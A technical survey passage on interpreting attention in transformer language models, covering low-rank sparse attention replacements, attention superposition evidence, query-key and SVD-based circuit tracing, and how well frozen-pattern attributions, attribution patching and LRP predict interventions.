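Multi-token transcoders inherit the original heads' patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead trained a replacement layer that computes its own. They call it low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. "Low-rank" refers to the OV circuits. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction at the source tokens and writes a single direction at the destination. Leaving out biases, its activation is

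z_D^h = Σ_S A^h(D,S) (w_v^h · x_S)

At each token, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. The layer is trained only to predict the original attention layer's output from its input.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
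| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has far fewer QK circuits than heads, because 64 heads share each circuit in Pythia and 128 do in Llama. So although Lorsa has about 500 times as many heads as Pythia's original layer, it has only eight times as many attention patterns. He et al. tried smaller QK circuits, which would have let more heads have their own, but performance dropped sharply. They acknowledge that a group of heads sharing a QK circuit is almost the same as an ordinary head whose value dimensions are only occasionally active.

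However, Lorsa does more than copy the original attention patterns. It left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK weights were fixed to those of the original heads, and 11.3% when it learned them from scratch. The improvement is small, so most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on finding new patterns.

Once the attention patterns are frozen, the activation of a Lorsa head splits into contributions from source tokens, as in DFA, but without summing over heads. One head in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". It attends from a token such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same token. It reads features for "you" there and writes a feature that makes "you" more likely as the next word.

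In Llama, some Lorsa heads retrieve the numbers in a sum. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way: one responds to numbers from 38 to 63, one to numbers from 55 to 99, and one to numbers ending in 2. (These ranges are summaries of where each head is active across possible sums, so they show what information is available rather than how the model adds.)

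To compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, the team had GPT-4o describe each unit from examples and then use the description to predict its behaviour on other text. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six, SAEs in three, and the other 15 showed no clear difference. Lorsa shares some problems with attention SAEs. Most of its heads are inactive, and its errors tend to occur on the same tokens as SAE errors and in similar directions. In early attempts, the researchers failed to find Lorsa heads that affect each other through queries or keys, as previous-token and induction heads do.

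The same group has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, so that every attention and MLP layer has a sparse replacement. The group calls the result a complete replacement model, which was released in April 2026 according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's graphs also show the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to each Lorsa node's attention, so a user can see both what the node moved and why it attended there. But these contributions explain the learned replacement's attention, and the original heads may attend for other reasons.

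### How good is the evidence for attention superposition?

The survey of GPT-2 Small and ablations of heads such as 10.2 are good evidence that a head can have several unrelated functions. There is weaker evidence that a single function can be spread over several heads, although this second claim is the main reason to reject the head as a unit.

Jermyn and colleagues tested this hypothesis by training a version of their transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Some gap would be likely even without superposition, because a feature that can use any combination of heads has more freedom than one limited to a single head. Stronger evidence is that the single-head features attended much more often between seemingly unrelated tokens, as we would expect if each head's pattern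 mixed several functions. The team describes the combined result as only a "moderate update" towards the hypothesis.

He and colleagues measured how the original heads of Pythia-160M contribute to each Lorsa head. For every Lorsa head, they counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of its output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
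| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

These figures, from the paper's appendix, imply that about half of the units are spread over several heads, but the main text gives about 25%. Either way, the count doesn't distinguish superposition from redundancy. For instance, the "you" head draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both of which do induction. If two heads do the same job, a replacement designed to use fewer active units may merge them, even if each head would make sense alone.

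SAE features built by several heads are ambiguous for a similar reason. The SAE may have merged slightly different features, as it may have done with the "Which" feature. There is no confirmed case in a real large language model, so the clearest example is still an artificial one that Anthropic researchers built, with five known functions spread over two heads. To confirm a natural case, one could look for the cancellation in the earlier example. Removing one head should then make a feature pick up information from the particular wrong tokens that the head had been cancelling.

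Functions may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for each layer to reach the same error. The two layers contained the model's clearest induction heads, so this may again reflect repeated work rather than a function spread over both. Either way, a method that examines one layer at a time would miss the connection.

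### Learned query and key dictionaries

Another approach keeps the heads and learns which features determine their attention. Training an ordinary SAE on the queries and keys doesn't show which query features interact with which key features. It also uses capacity on differences that barely affect the attention weights. For example, if one token scores 3 and another −8, lowering the second score to −12 hardly changes the weights.

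A bilinear query-key dictionary addresses both. It consists of two sparse networks that read the residual stream, one to predict the queries and the other to predict the keys. Training mainly rewards them for reproducing the attention pattern that results. Multiplying their decoder vectors then gives a table M with an entry for every query feature, key feature and head. In a second stage of training, each entry gets a multiplier, called a mask, and a penalty pushes as many multipliers as possible to zero:

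score(D,S) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(D) M_ij m_ij g_j(S)

Here f_i and g_j are the activations of the query and key features, and m_ij is the mask. The formula leaves out a bias term. The pairs the mask keeps should be the ones that matter to the attention pattern.

In an early test on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, each network had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. The table started with about 69 million entries, and masking removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. Much of this reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that had died during training, whose entries could be removed without any loss. Among the live features, masking removed 80% to 90% of the pairs.

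Some surviving pairs were easy to understand, such as one that connected a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that might be the day. In layer 10, several different query features directed attention to names. This might help explain why GPT-2 Small has so many name-mover heads, since each could respond to a different mix of reasons for retrieving a name. Many other pairs were hard to interpret. The method also has to build the full table before pruning it, which takes much more computation as the dictionaries grow, and it doesn't explain what information the heads move.

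Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the table with QK diagonalization, which lets each query feature interact with only one corresponding key feature. With one direction per feature, they couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately while keeping the number of active features well below the size of a head. However many features they added, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the contribution. These were often interpretable, including one for induction on surnames. The team suspects that many attention functions need several directions for both the query and the key.

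*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows why a query feature is hard to interpret without the key features it interacts with. One component of a layer 1 query matrix is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "are". On some of those verbs it has no causal effect, because it affects attention only when an earlier token activates a matching key component.

### Signals in the weights

The singular value decomposition is a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts. Applied to a head's QK weights, it produces matched pairs of directions without any training:

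W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each direction u_k on the query side interacts only with its partner v_k on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of the interaction. An attention score, before division by √d_head, is therefore

Σ_k (x_D · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_S)

In GPT-2 Small this sum has about 64 terms, one for each dimension of the head, while a table of SAE feature pairs may have thousands.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few of the terms usually account for the score. They looked at cases in 256 IOI prompts where a head puts more than half of its attention on one token other than the first. They discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 3.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.9, the last four add up to −0.3, so the first two are the signal. The signal typically had 20 terms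 or fewer, often two or three.

They continue the trace by checking which earlier heads wrote in those few directions. This takes one run of the model, with no SAE and no second prompt for comparison. The 2024 version covered only attention heads, not MLP layers.

Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* accounts for competing tokens by replacing the softmax with a linear measure called relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens the head could attend to. If a token receives more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. Because the measure is linear in the scores, Franco and Crovella can divide it exactly among singular directions and upstream components. They call the resulting method attention-causal communication (ACC) in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language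 Models* (2025).

Relative attention can mislead because it gives every competing token equal importance. Suppose the attended token scores 6, one close competitor scores 5 and eight other tokens score −2. The attended token's weight is 0.730. If an upstream component lowers the eight irrelevant scores to −6, relative attention rises from 7.2 to 10.8, but the actual weight rises only to 0.731. This linear measure would give that component about a third of the credit, even though it has almost no effect on the weight.

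Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, fix this in a method called ACC++, which uses the real softmax. For a given head, destination and source, it works as follows:

1. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
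2. It ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the recorded input. This helps where the softmax is so saturated that the gradient at the recorded input is close to zero.
3. It removes the candidates in order, recalculating the attention weight each time, and stops when the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

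It then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals. For models with rotary position encodings, it rotates the token vectors first so that a single decomposition works for each head at all distances.

The circuits are much smaller than those from the linear measure. These are the averages on the IOI task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
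| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Part of the reduction comes from using the softmax and part from choosing components and directions together instead of separately. Most of the signals lie along one singular direction.

On the IOI task, ACC++ supports what Kissane and colleagues found with SAEs. In "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeller describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first of the two names, head 9.9 instead receives very different signals for more general kinds of repetition and structure. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement on the role of the name's position is stronger evidence than either provides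 alone.

Because ACC++ makes a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could also compare circuits across prompts. GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence, so a circuit averaged over many wordings would hide differences in how the model does the task.

The labels on individual signals call for more caution. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if a judge matched the description to the signal's strongest contexts more often than to random ones. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is weak because a vague description can pass it. ACC++ also depends on the choice of threshold, and its trace stops at MLP layers,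 as RDFA's does.

### Rules for when a feature fires

The methods so far produce features or circuits that someone still has to interpret. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* proposes describing an attention-output feature by the patterns in the text that raise or lower it. The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on each head of GPT-2 Small and used existing residual-stream SAEs for the head's inputs. They then used the weights to calculate how strongly a query feature attends to a key feature and how much that key feature raises or lowers the output feature.

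These numbers lead to three types of rule, all of which occur in the model's first layer:

- **Skip-gram rules.** One feature fires at "then" if "If" came earlier, with any words in between. The head attends from "then" to "If", and "If" raises the feature.
- **Absence rules.** Another feature fires at "com" if "://" came earlier, as in a web address, unless the text also contains "twitter".
- **Counting rules.** A third feature tends to fire more strongly at "games" the more often "games" has already appeared.

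In the "twitter" rule, the word "twitter" attracts more attention from "com" than "://" does, but it directly lowers the output feature only very slightly. It suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://". Attribution with frozen attention patterns would therefore give "twitter" a contribution close to zero, even if it is the reason the feature didn't fire.

A head that takes an average can still count how often a token appears if it also attends to the start-of-text token. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the start-of-text token and to every "games", and gives no attention to other tokens. One "games" in the text then gets half of the attention, two together get two thirds, and three get three quarters. The feature's bias can then set how many are needed for the feature to fire.

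With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs, so the researchers examined only 10,000 candidates for each output feature. They chose the 100 key features that raise the output feature the most and the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each. To test the resulting skip-gram rules, they used them to predict whether a feature would fire on its strongest examples and on random texts where it did not fire. About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though they did worse in later layers. Random texts rarely resemble a feature's strongest examples, so the test does little to catch rules that are too broad.

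Absence rules are common. The paper reports them in over a fourth of first-layer features in its abstract and over a third in its introduction, and they become more frequent in later layers. When the researchers added suppressing words to texts that activate first-layer features, the average activation fell further with each copy. An analyst who reads only the examples where a feature fires would rarely discover such a rule, because it stops the feature from firing.

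A list of 100 rules is still hard to read, and beyond the first layer each rule refers to features that also need explaining.

### Training the model to attend sparsely

Another option is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler, instead of looking for a better description of the attention it already has. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* retrains GPT-2 so that most attention connections have no effect, and compares attribution graphs for the original and retrained models. Over ten graphs, 90% of the attribution through attention was accounted for by 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. In one case, five heads accounted for what took more than forty in the original. However, the explanations apply to the retrained model, and sparse training may have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one.

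## How well do fixed-pattern attributions predict interventions?

An attribution can be right in two senses. Its contributions can sum to the activation they explain, and they can predict what happens when someone changes a component of the original model. Attributions with frozen attention patterns always sum correctly, even on a prompt where all the important computation is in choosing where to attend. Researchers have to intervene on the model to test the predictions, and the result depends on whether they let the attention patterns change in response.

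*DifFRACT*, which builds attribution graphs for image-generating models, reports both checks. The contributions to a feature would sum exactly to its pre-activation minus a constant, but the paper drops contributions smaller than 0.001, so the sum is off by a median of 6.5% for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the median is 43%, largely because that model's features are much weaker, so the same small losses make up a bigger share of the total. Its graphs still predict interventions only moderately worse, with a median correlation between predicted and measured effects of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for FLUX.1[schnell].

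### Tests of attribution graphs in language models

The best-known tests come from Ameisen and colleagues, who used graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which measure the total strength of all paths from one feature to another. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence score but no measured effect, or the reverse.

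A Spearman correlation measures only how well the effects are ranked. A graph could overstate every effect by a factor of three and still score 1. The influence scores also have no sign, so the team took the absolute value of each measured change. The test therefore couldn't catch a graph that predicted an increase where the real effect was a decrease.

On the same number of prompts, the team measured how much ablating each feature shifted the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's influence on the output predicted this shift best, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output, and then its activation. The longer paths in the graph therefore add useful information, at least for finding the features that matter most.

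Ameisen and colleagues don't mention attention when they describe the 20-prompt ablation test, but they say they generally keep attention patterns at their unperturbed values in perturbation experiments. They almost certainly did so here too. If so, the 0.72 doesn't include the error that comes from freezing attention, because attention was also frozen in the model they tested.

### Why direct edges nearly always pass

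Ameisen and colleagues point out a further problem with such tests. When attention is frozen, an intervention is "nearly forced" to confirm the direct edges of the graph.

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so adding a change at each of them during a run could count the same effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers, so the MLPs in that range can't react to the change. The model runs normally only after that range.

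Suppose feature A has an edge of 3.10 to feature B, and B reads the residual stream at the end of the range. If A is removed while the MLP outputs and attention patterns are held fixed, the change can reach B only along the residual stream and through OV circuits, which are the same linear paths that the edge adds up. The experiment therefore repeats the calculation that produced the edge, and B's pre-activation must fall by 3.10, apart from any change in the normalisation scale.

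If the graph has A exciting B, B exciting a third feature C, and C raising the score of a word, then the effect of changing A on B is guaranteed by construction. The effects on C and the word are more informative because they depend on how the model's real MLPs respond to the change in B. Some of the pairs behind the 0.72 correlation probably have guaranteed effects like A's on B, so part of that correlation is also guaranteed by construction.

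### Errors that grow with depth

The same team also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same small change in the replacement model and the original, then compared how activations shifted in later layers. The changes, each made at a single token, included shifts in random directions and changes to upstream features.

One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because when two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one leaves 36% of the other's squared length unexplained. Over further layers the agreement got much worse, and the sizes of the shifts diverged faster than their directions.

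According to a footnote, the team froze attention in the original model too. This test therefore measures the errors from the transcoders and the frozen normalisation, but not the additional error from freezing attention, so 0.8 overstates the accuracy of fixed-pattern attribution.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model doesn't recalculate LayerNorm's denominators. Recalculated denominators would grow with the residual vector and limit the change. Larger transcoders had slightly worse errors in direction and clearly worse errors in size.

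These results are compatible with the many case studies in which interventions worked, partly because those studies used a less demanding test. The team usually changes a group of related features together and checks whether other groups go up or down. They choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changes. On one prompt, reversing a feature had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply it by −5 to get a noticeable one.

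In one addition example, the graph correctly predicted which path an intervention would weaken, but not what the model would answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

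### Letting attention respond

*DifFRACT* runs the ablations that the language-model tests leave out. It ablates features in the original image model and lets everything else respond, including attention. The paper argues that perturbing the replacement model would prove nothing, because the result agrees with the graph by definition.

FLUX.1[schnell] turns noise into an image in four steps and has separate streams of tokens for the image and the prompt. In each of 86 graphs, the team chose the 30 features with the most influence on the others. They subtracted each feature's contribution from its MLP's output at one token and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. This gave measurements for 870 pairs of features per graph to compare with the graph's influence scores.

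| Test | Attention during the test | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, effect of one feature on another | Almost certainly frozen | Spearman 0.72 |
| Language model, all activations one layer later | Frozen | Cosine similarity about 0.8 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], graphs of image features | Free | Spearman 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], graphs of text features | Free | Spearman 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], graphs of image features | Free | Spearman 0.62 |
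| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, graphs of image features | Free | Spearman 0.58 |

The gap between these correlations and 0.72 is a poor measure of how much freezing attention lowers the correlation, because the models, the transcoders and the way of choosing pairs all differ. The image results do show that graphs with frozen patterns can rank effects fairly well in a model whose attention is free to change.

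Fixed-pattern attributions predict individual effects less well. Among pairs with about the same influence score, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. The correlation varied between graphs, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features. A correlation over 870 pairs can stay high even if the graph's scores are badly wrong for the few pairs that act through attention. The 86 graphs came from the team's own case studies, chosen because the team saw something to test in the graphs, so prompts where attention is crucial may be rare among them.

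A more practical test is whether a graph helps someone choose what to intervene on. Image models tend to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The team suppressed a "red" feature together with three companion features, and compared several ways of choosing the companions. All the interventions multiplied the features' activations by −80. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced an image judged the results for 8 prompts with 30 random starting points each:

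| How the team chose the three companions | Object has the requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| No companions, "red" feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's tokens | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the "red" feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

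The graph's companions got the colour right more often than co-activation's, but the difference isn't statistically significant. They did destroy fewer objects. On FLUX.1[dev], with a vision-language model as the judge, the difference in colour was larger. Among images that were red without intervention, the graph's companions fixed 81.9% and co-activation's fixed 62.7%. So the graphs contain causal information that activation statistics miss, although co-activation achieves much of the same effect. A multiplier of −80 is also far outside the range where the graph could predict the size of a change.

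### Frozen and unfrozen ablations of the same head

To isolate the effect of freezing attention, we need to run the same intervention on the same model with and without frozen patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes both versions for ablating a head. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets every later layer recalculate its queries, keys and values. Pattern-preserving ablation records all the attention weights in one run, then runs the model again with the head removed and the recorded weights in place, so the loss of the head can affect later heads only through their values.

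They note that the two versions gave similar results, and use the second. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Their models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and some had only one layer. In a one-layer model the two ablations are identical, because there is no later head whose pattern could change. They also measured how well a model's predictions match human reading times. That is an average over long texts, so it could easily hide large differences on particular prompts.

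Kamath and colleagues repeated the "Aunt Sally" steering experiment, which uses a single prompt, but froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering. They then needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

They attribute this to self-repair, or the "hydra head" effect, in which other components take over the function of one that has been disabled. The researchers who traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small had seen something similar when they ablated the name-mover heads and other heads partly replaced them. In the Haiku experiment, freezing the patterns apparently kept later heads from compensating for the ones that had stopped attending.

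Suppose that head P adds 2 units to the score of "Sally", and a later head Q would add 3 if it gave "Sally" all its attention. With P active, Q gives "Sally" a weight of only 0.1, so the total is 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. If P is ablated with frozen patterns, the total falls to 0.3, a drop of 2, which equals P's attribution. If the patterns are free to change and Q raises its weight to 0.6, the total falls to 1.8, a drop of only 0.5.

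Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. P supplied 2 of the 2.3 units on this prompt, so an ablation with free patterns understates its role there. But someone who wants to change the model's answer by removing P needs to know about the 0.5. Self-repair can also happen through MLP layers, even when attention is frozen.

The frozen attribution is too large in this example, but it can also be too small. Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer about the yellow banana from "Yes" to "No" by changing only the queries of certain heads. A frozen-pattern attribution assigns zero to that change at those heads, so it misses the whole effect. The available results don't support a general correction in either direction.

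### Attribution patching and saturated softmax

Another family of methods keeps the attention patterns free and approximates their response. Attribution patching (AtP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, is a fast estimate of activation patching. If n is an activation and L is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing n is

estimate = (n_new − n_old) · ∂L/∂n

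Attribution patching (AtP) uses a gradient that passes through the softmax, so its estimate includes the response of the attention patterns, though only to first order. A frozen attribution omits that response. AtP is also much faster than activation patching, which needs a separate run for each activation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and AtP estimates the effect of patching each of them with two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

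Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which this estimate misses important components. The first is saturation, in which a head already gives one token almost all its attention and so has a near-zero gradient. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that AtP wrongly ranked low were queries and keys in saturated heads.

Their correction is to recalculate the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it. For a patched query or key, they work out the new attention weights and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

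estimate = Σ_S [A_new(D,S) − A_old(D,S)] × ∂L/∂A(D,S)

For a key, the correction also sums this estimate over all the later positions that could attend to it. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of components that AtP missed.

The second problem is cancellation, which can occur when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers by nearly the same amount. A small error in either estimate can then make the estimated total many times too small. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. Kramár and colleagues call the version with both corrections AtP\*.

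They use even the improved estimates only to shortlist components, then run real activation patching on the top-ranked ones. This procedure would also suit frozen attributions, except that the shortlist would miss any component that acts only by changing where heads attend, because its frozen attribution is zero.

Two years later, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argued that most of the remaining error comes from further downstream. They measured curvature, which is how quickly a gradient changes as the activation changes. The curvature of the whole network after a neuron was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature raised the error above 750%.

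Their own correction adds the second-order term for the whole network:

estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Computing Hδ takes only one more backward pass and doesn't require the full matrix. If the second term is small relative to the first, the simple estimate is probably sound, but if the ratio is near 1 or above, the error may be as large as the estimate. For large changes, δ can be split into several equal steps, each corrected separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

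We can compare these methods on the earlier example of a head with two source tokens, in the two cases where the upstream feature supplies only token 1's attention score.

| Method | Estimate when the score is ln 3 | Estimate when the score is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attribution | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, as in AtP | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Recalculated softmax, as in AtP\* | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.79 | 0.18 |
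| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| True effect | 0.75 | 1.49 |

With a score of 6, a single second-order step still fails badly, but the failure is detectable because the second-order term is about three times the first-order one. Recalculating the softmax is exact here only because nothing nonlinear follows the head. In a real model, MLPs and other heads follow it, and Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to them. Their evidence against local corrections concerns MLP neurons, so it doesn't contradict the finding that recalculating the softmax helps with queries and keys. They have not yet measured how well their method works on SAE features, whose ReLU adds another source of curvature.

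### Sharing credit between weights and values

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older way to explain a network's output. It starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. At an attention layer, it has to divide the score between the attention weights and the values they multiply.

One version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. This is the same choice as freezing the attention pattern. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP, which also gives credit to the weights and passes it back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP splits the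 credit for a product equally between its two factors. It also reports that AttnLRP did best in a comparison with an earlier form of LRP that holds the weights constant and several methods based on attention weights or gradients.

That result suggests that some of the attribution should go to the queries and keys, but an equal split doesn't predict interventions. Suppose an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 3 units to give 2.25, and AttnLRP assigns 1.125 to each factor. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 2.25, and the effect of a smaller change would depend on its size. The softmax rule also doesn't preserve the total attribution. AttnLRP's shares can show that the attention pattern mattered on a prompt, which CP-LRP's can't, but measuring the effect of an intervention still requires an experiment.

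### Measuring the gap on one prompt

Users of a frozen attribution can measure how much it leaves out on their own prompt by running the original model, saving every attention pattern, and then making the intervention twice. In one run, the saved patterns replace those of all heads after the point of intervention. In the other, the heads compute their patterns as usual. Both runs must use the same intervention strength and the same measure of the result.

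This gives three numbers to compare: the attribution's prediction, the effect with frozen patterns, and the effect with free patterns. Any difference between the first two comes from sources other than attention, such as MLPs, normalisation and transcoder errors, while any difference between the last two comes from changes in attention. In the self-repair example, the three numbers are 2, 2 and 0.5, so changes in attention account for the attribution's entire error.

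A small gap doesn't always mean that attention hardly changed. In the earlier worked example, where the feature g supplied both information and attention score at token 1, the gap is only 0.25, although the head's weight on token 1 fell from 0.75 to 0.5. One more run reveals this. It keeps the original values and inserts the patterns from the run with free attention:

| Values | Attention pattern | Drop in activation |
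|---|---|---|
| Changed | Original | 1.50 |
| Original | Changed | 0.75 |
| Changed | Changed | 1.75 |

The first two drops add up to 0.5 more than the third, and that excess is the joint term of the product rule.

If the gap between the frozen-pattern run and the free run is large, the next step is to find the heads responsible. One can start from the frozen-pattern run, unfreeze the patterns in one layer at a time, and see which layers move the result towards that of the free run. The separate changes need not add up to the full gap, because heads in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. But the heads that move the result the most are the ones whose attention scores are worth splitting into pairs of features.
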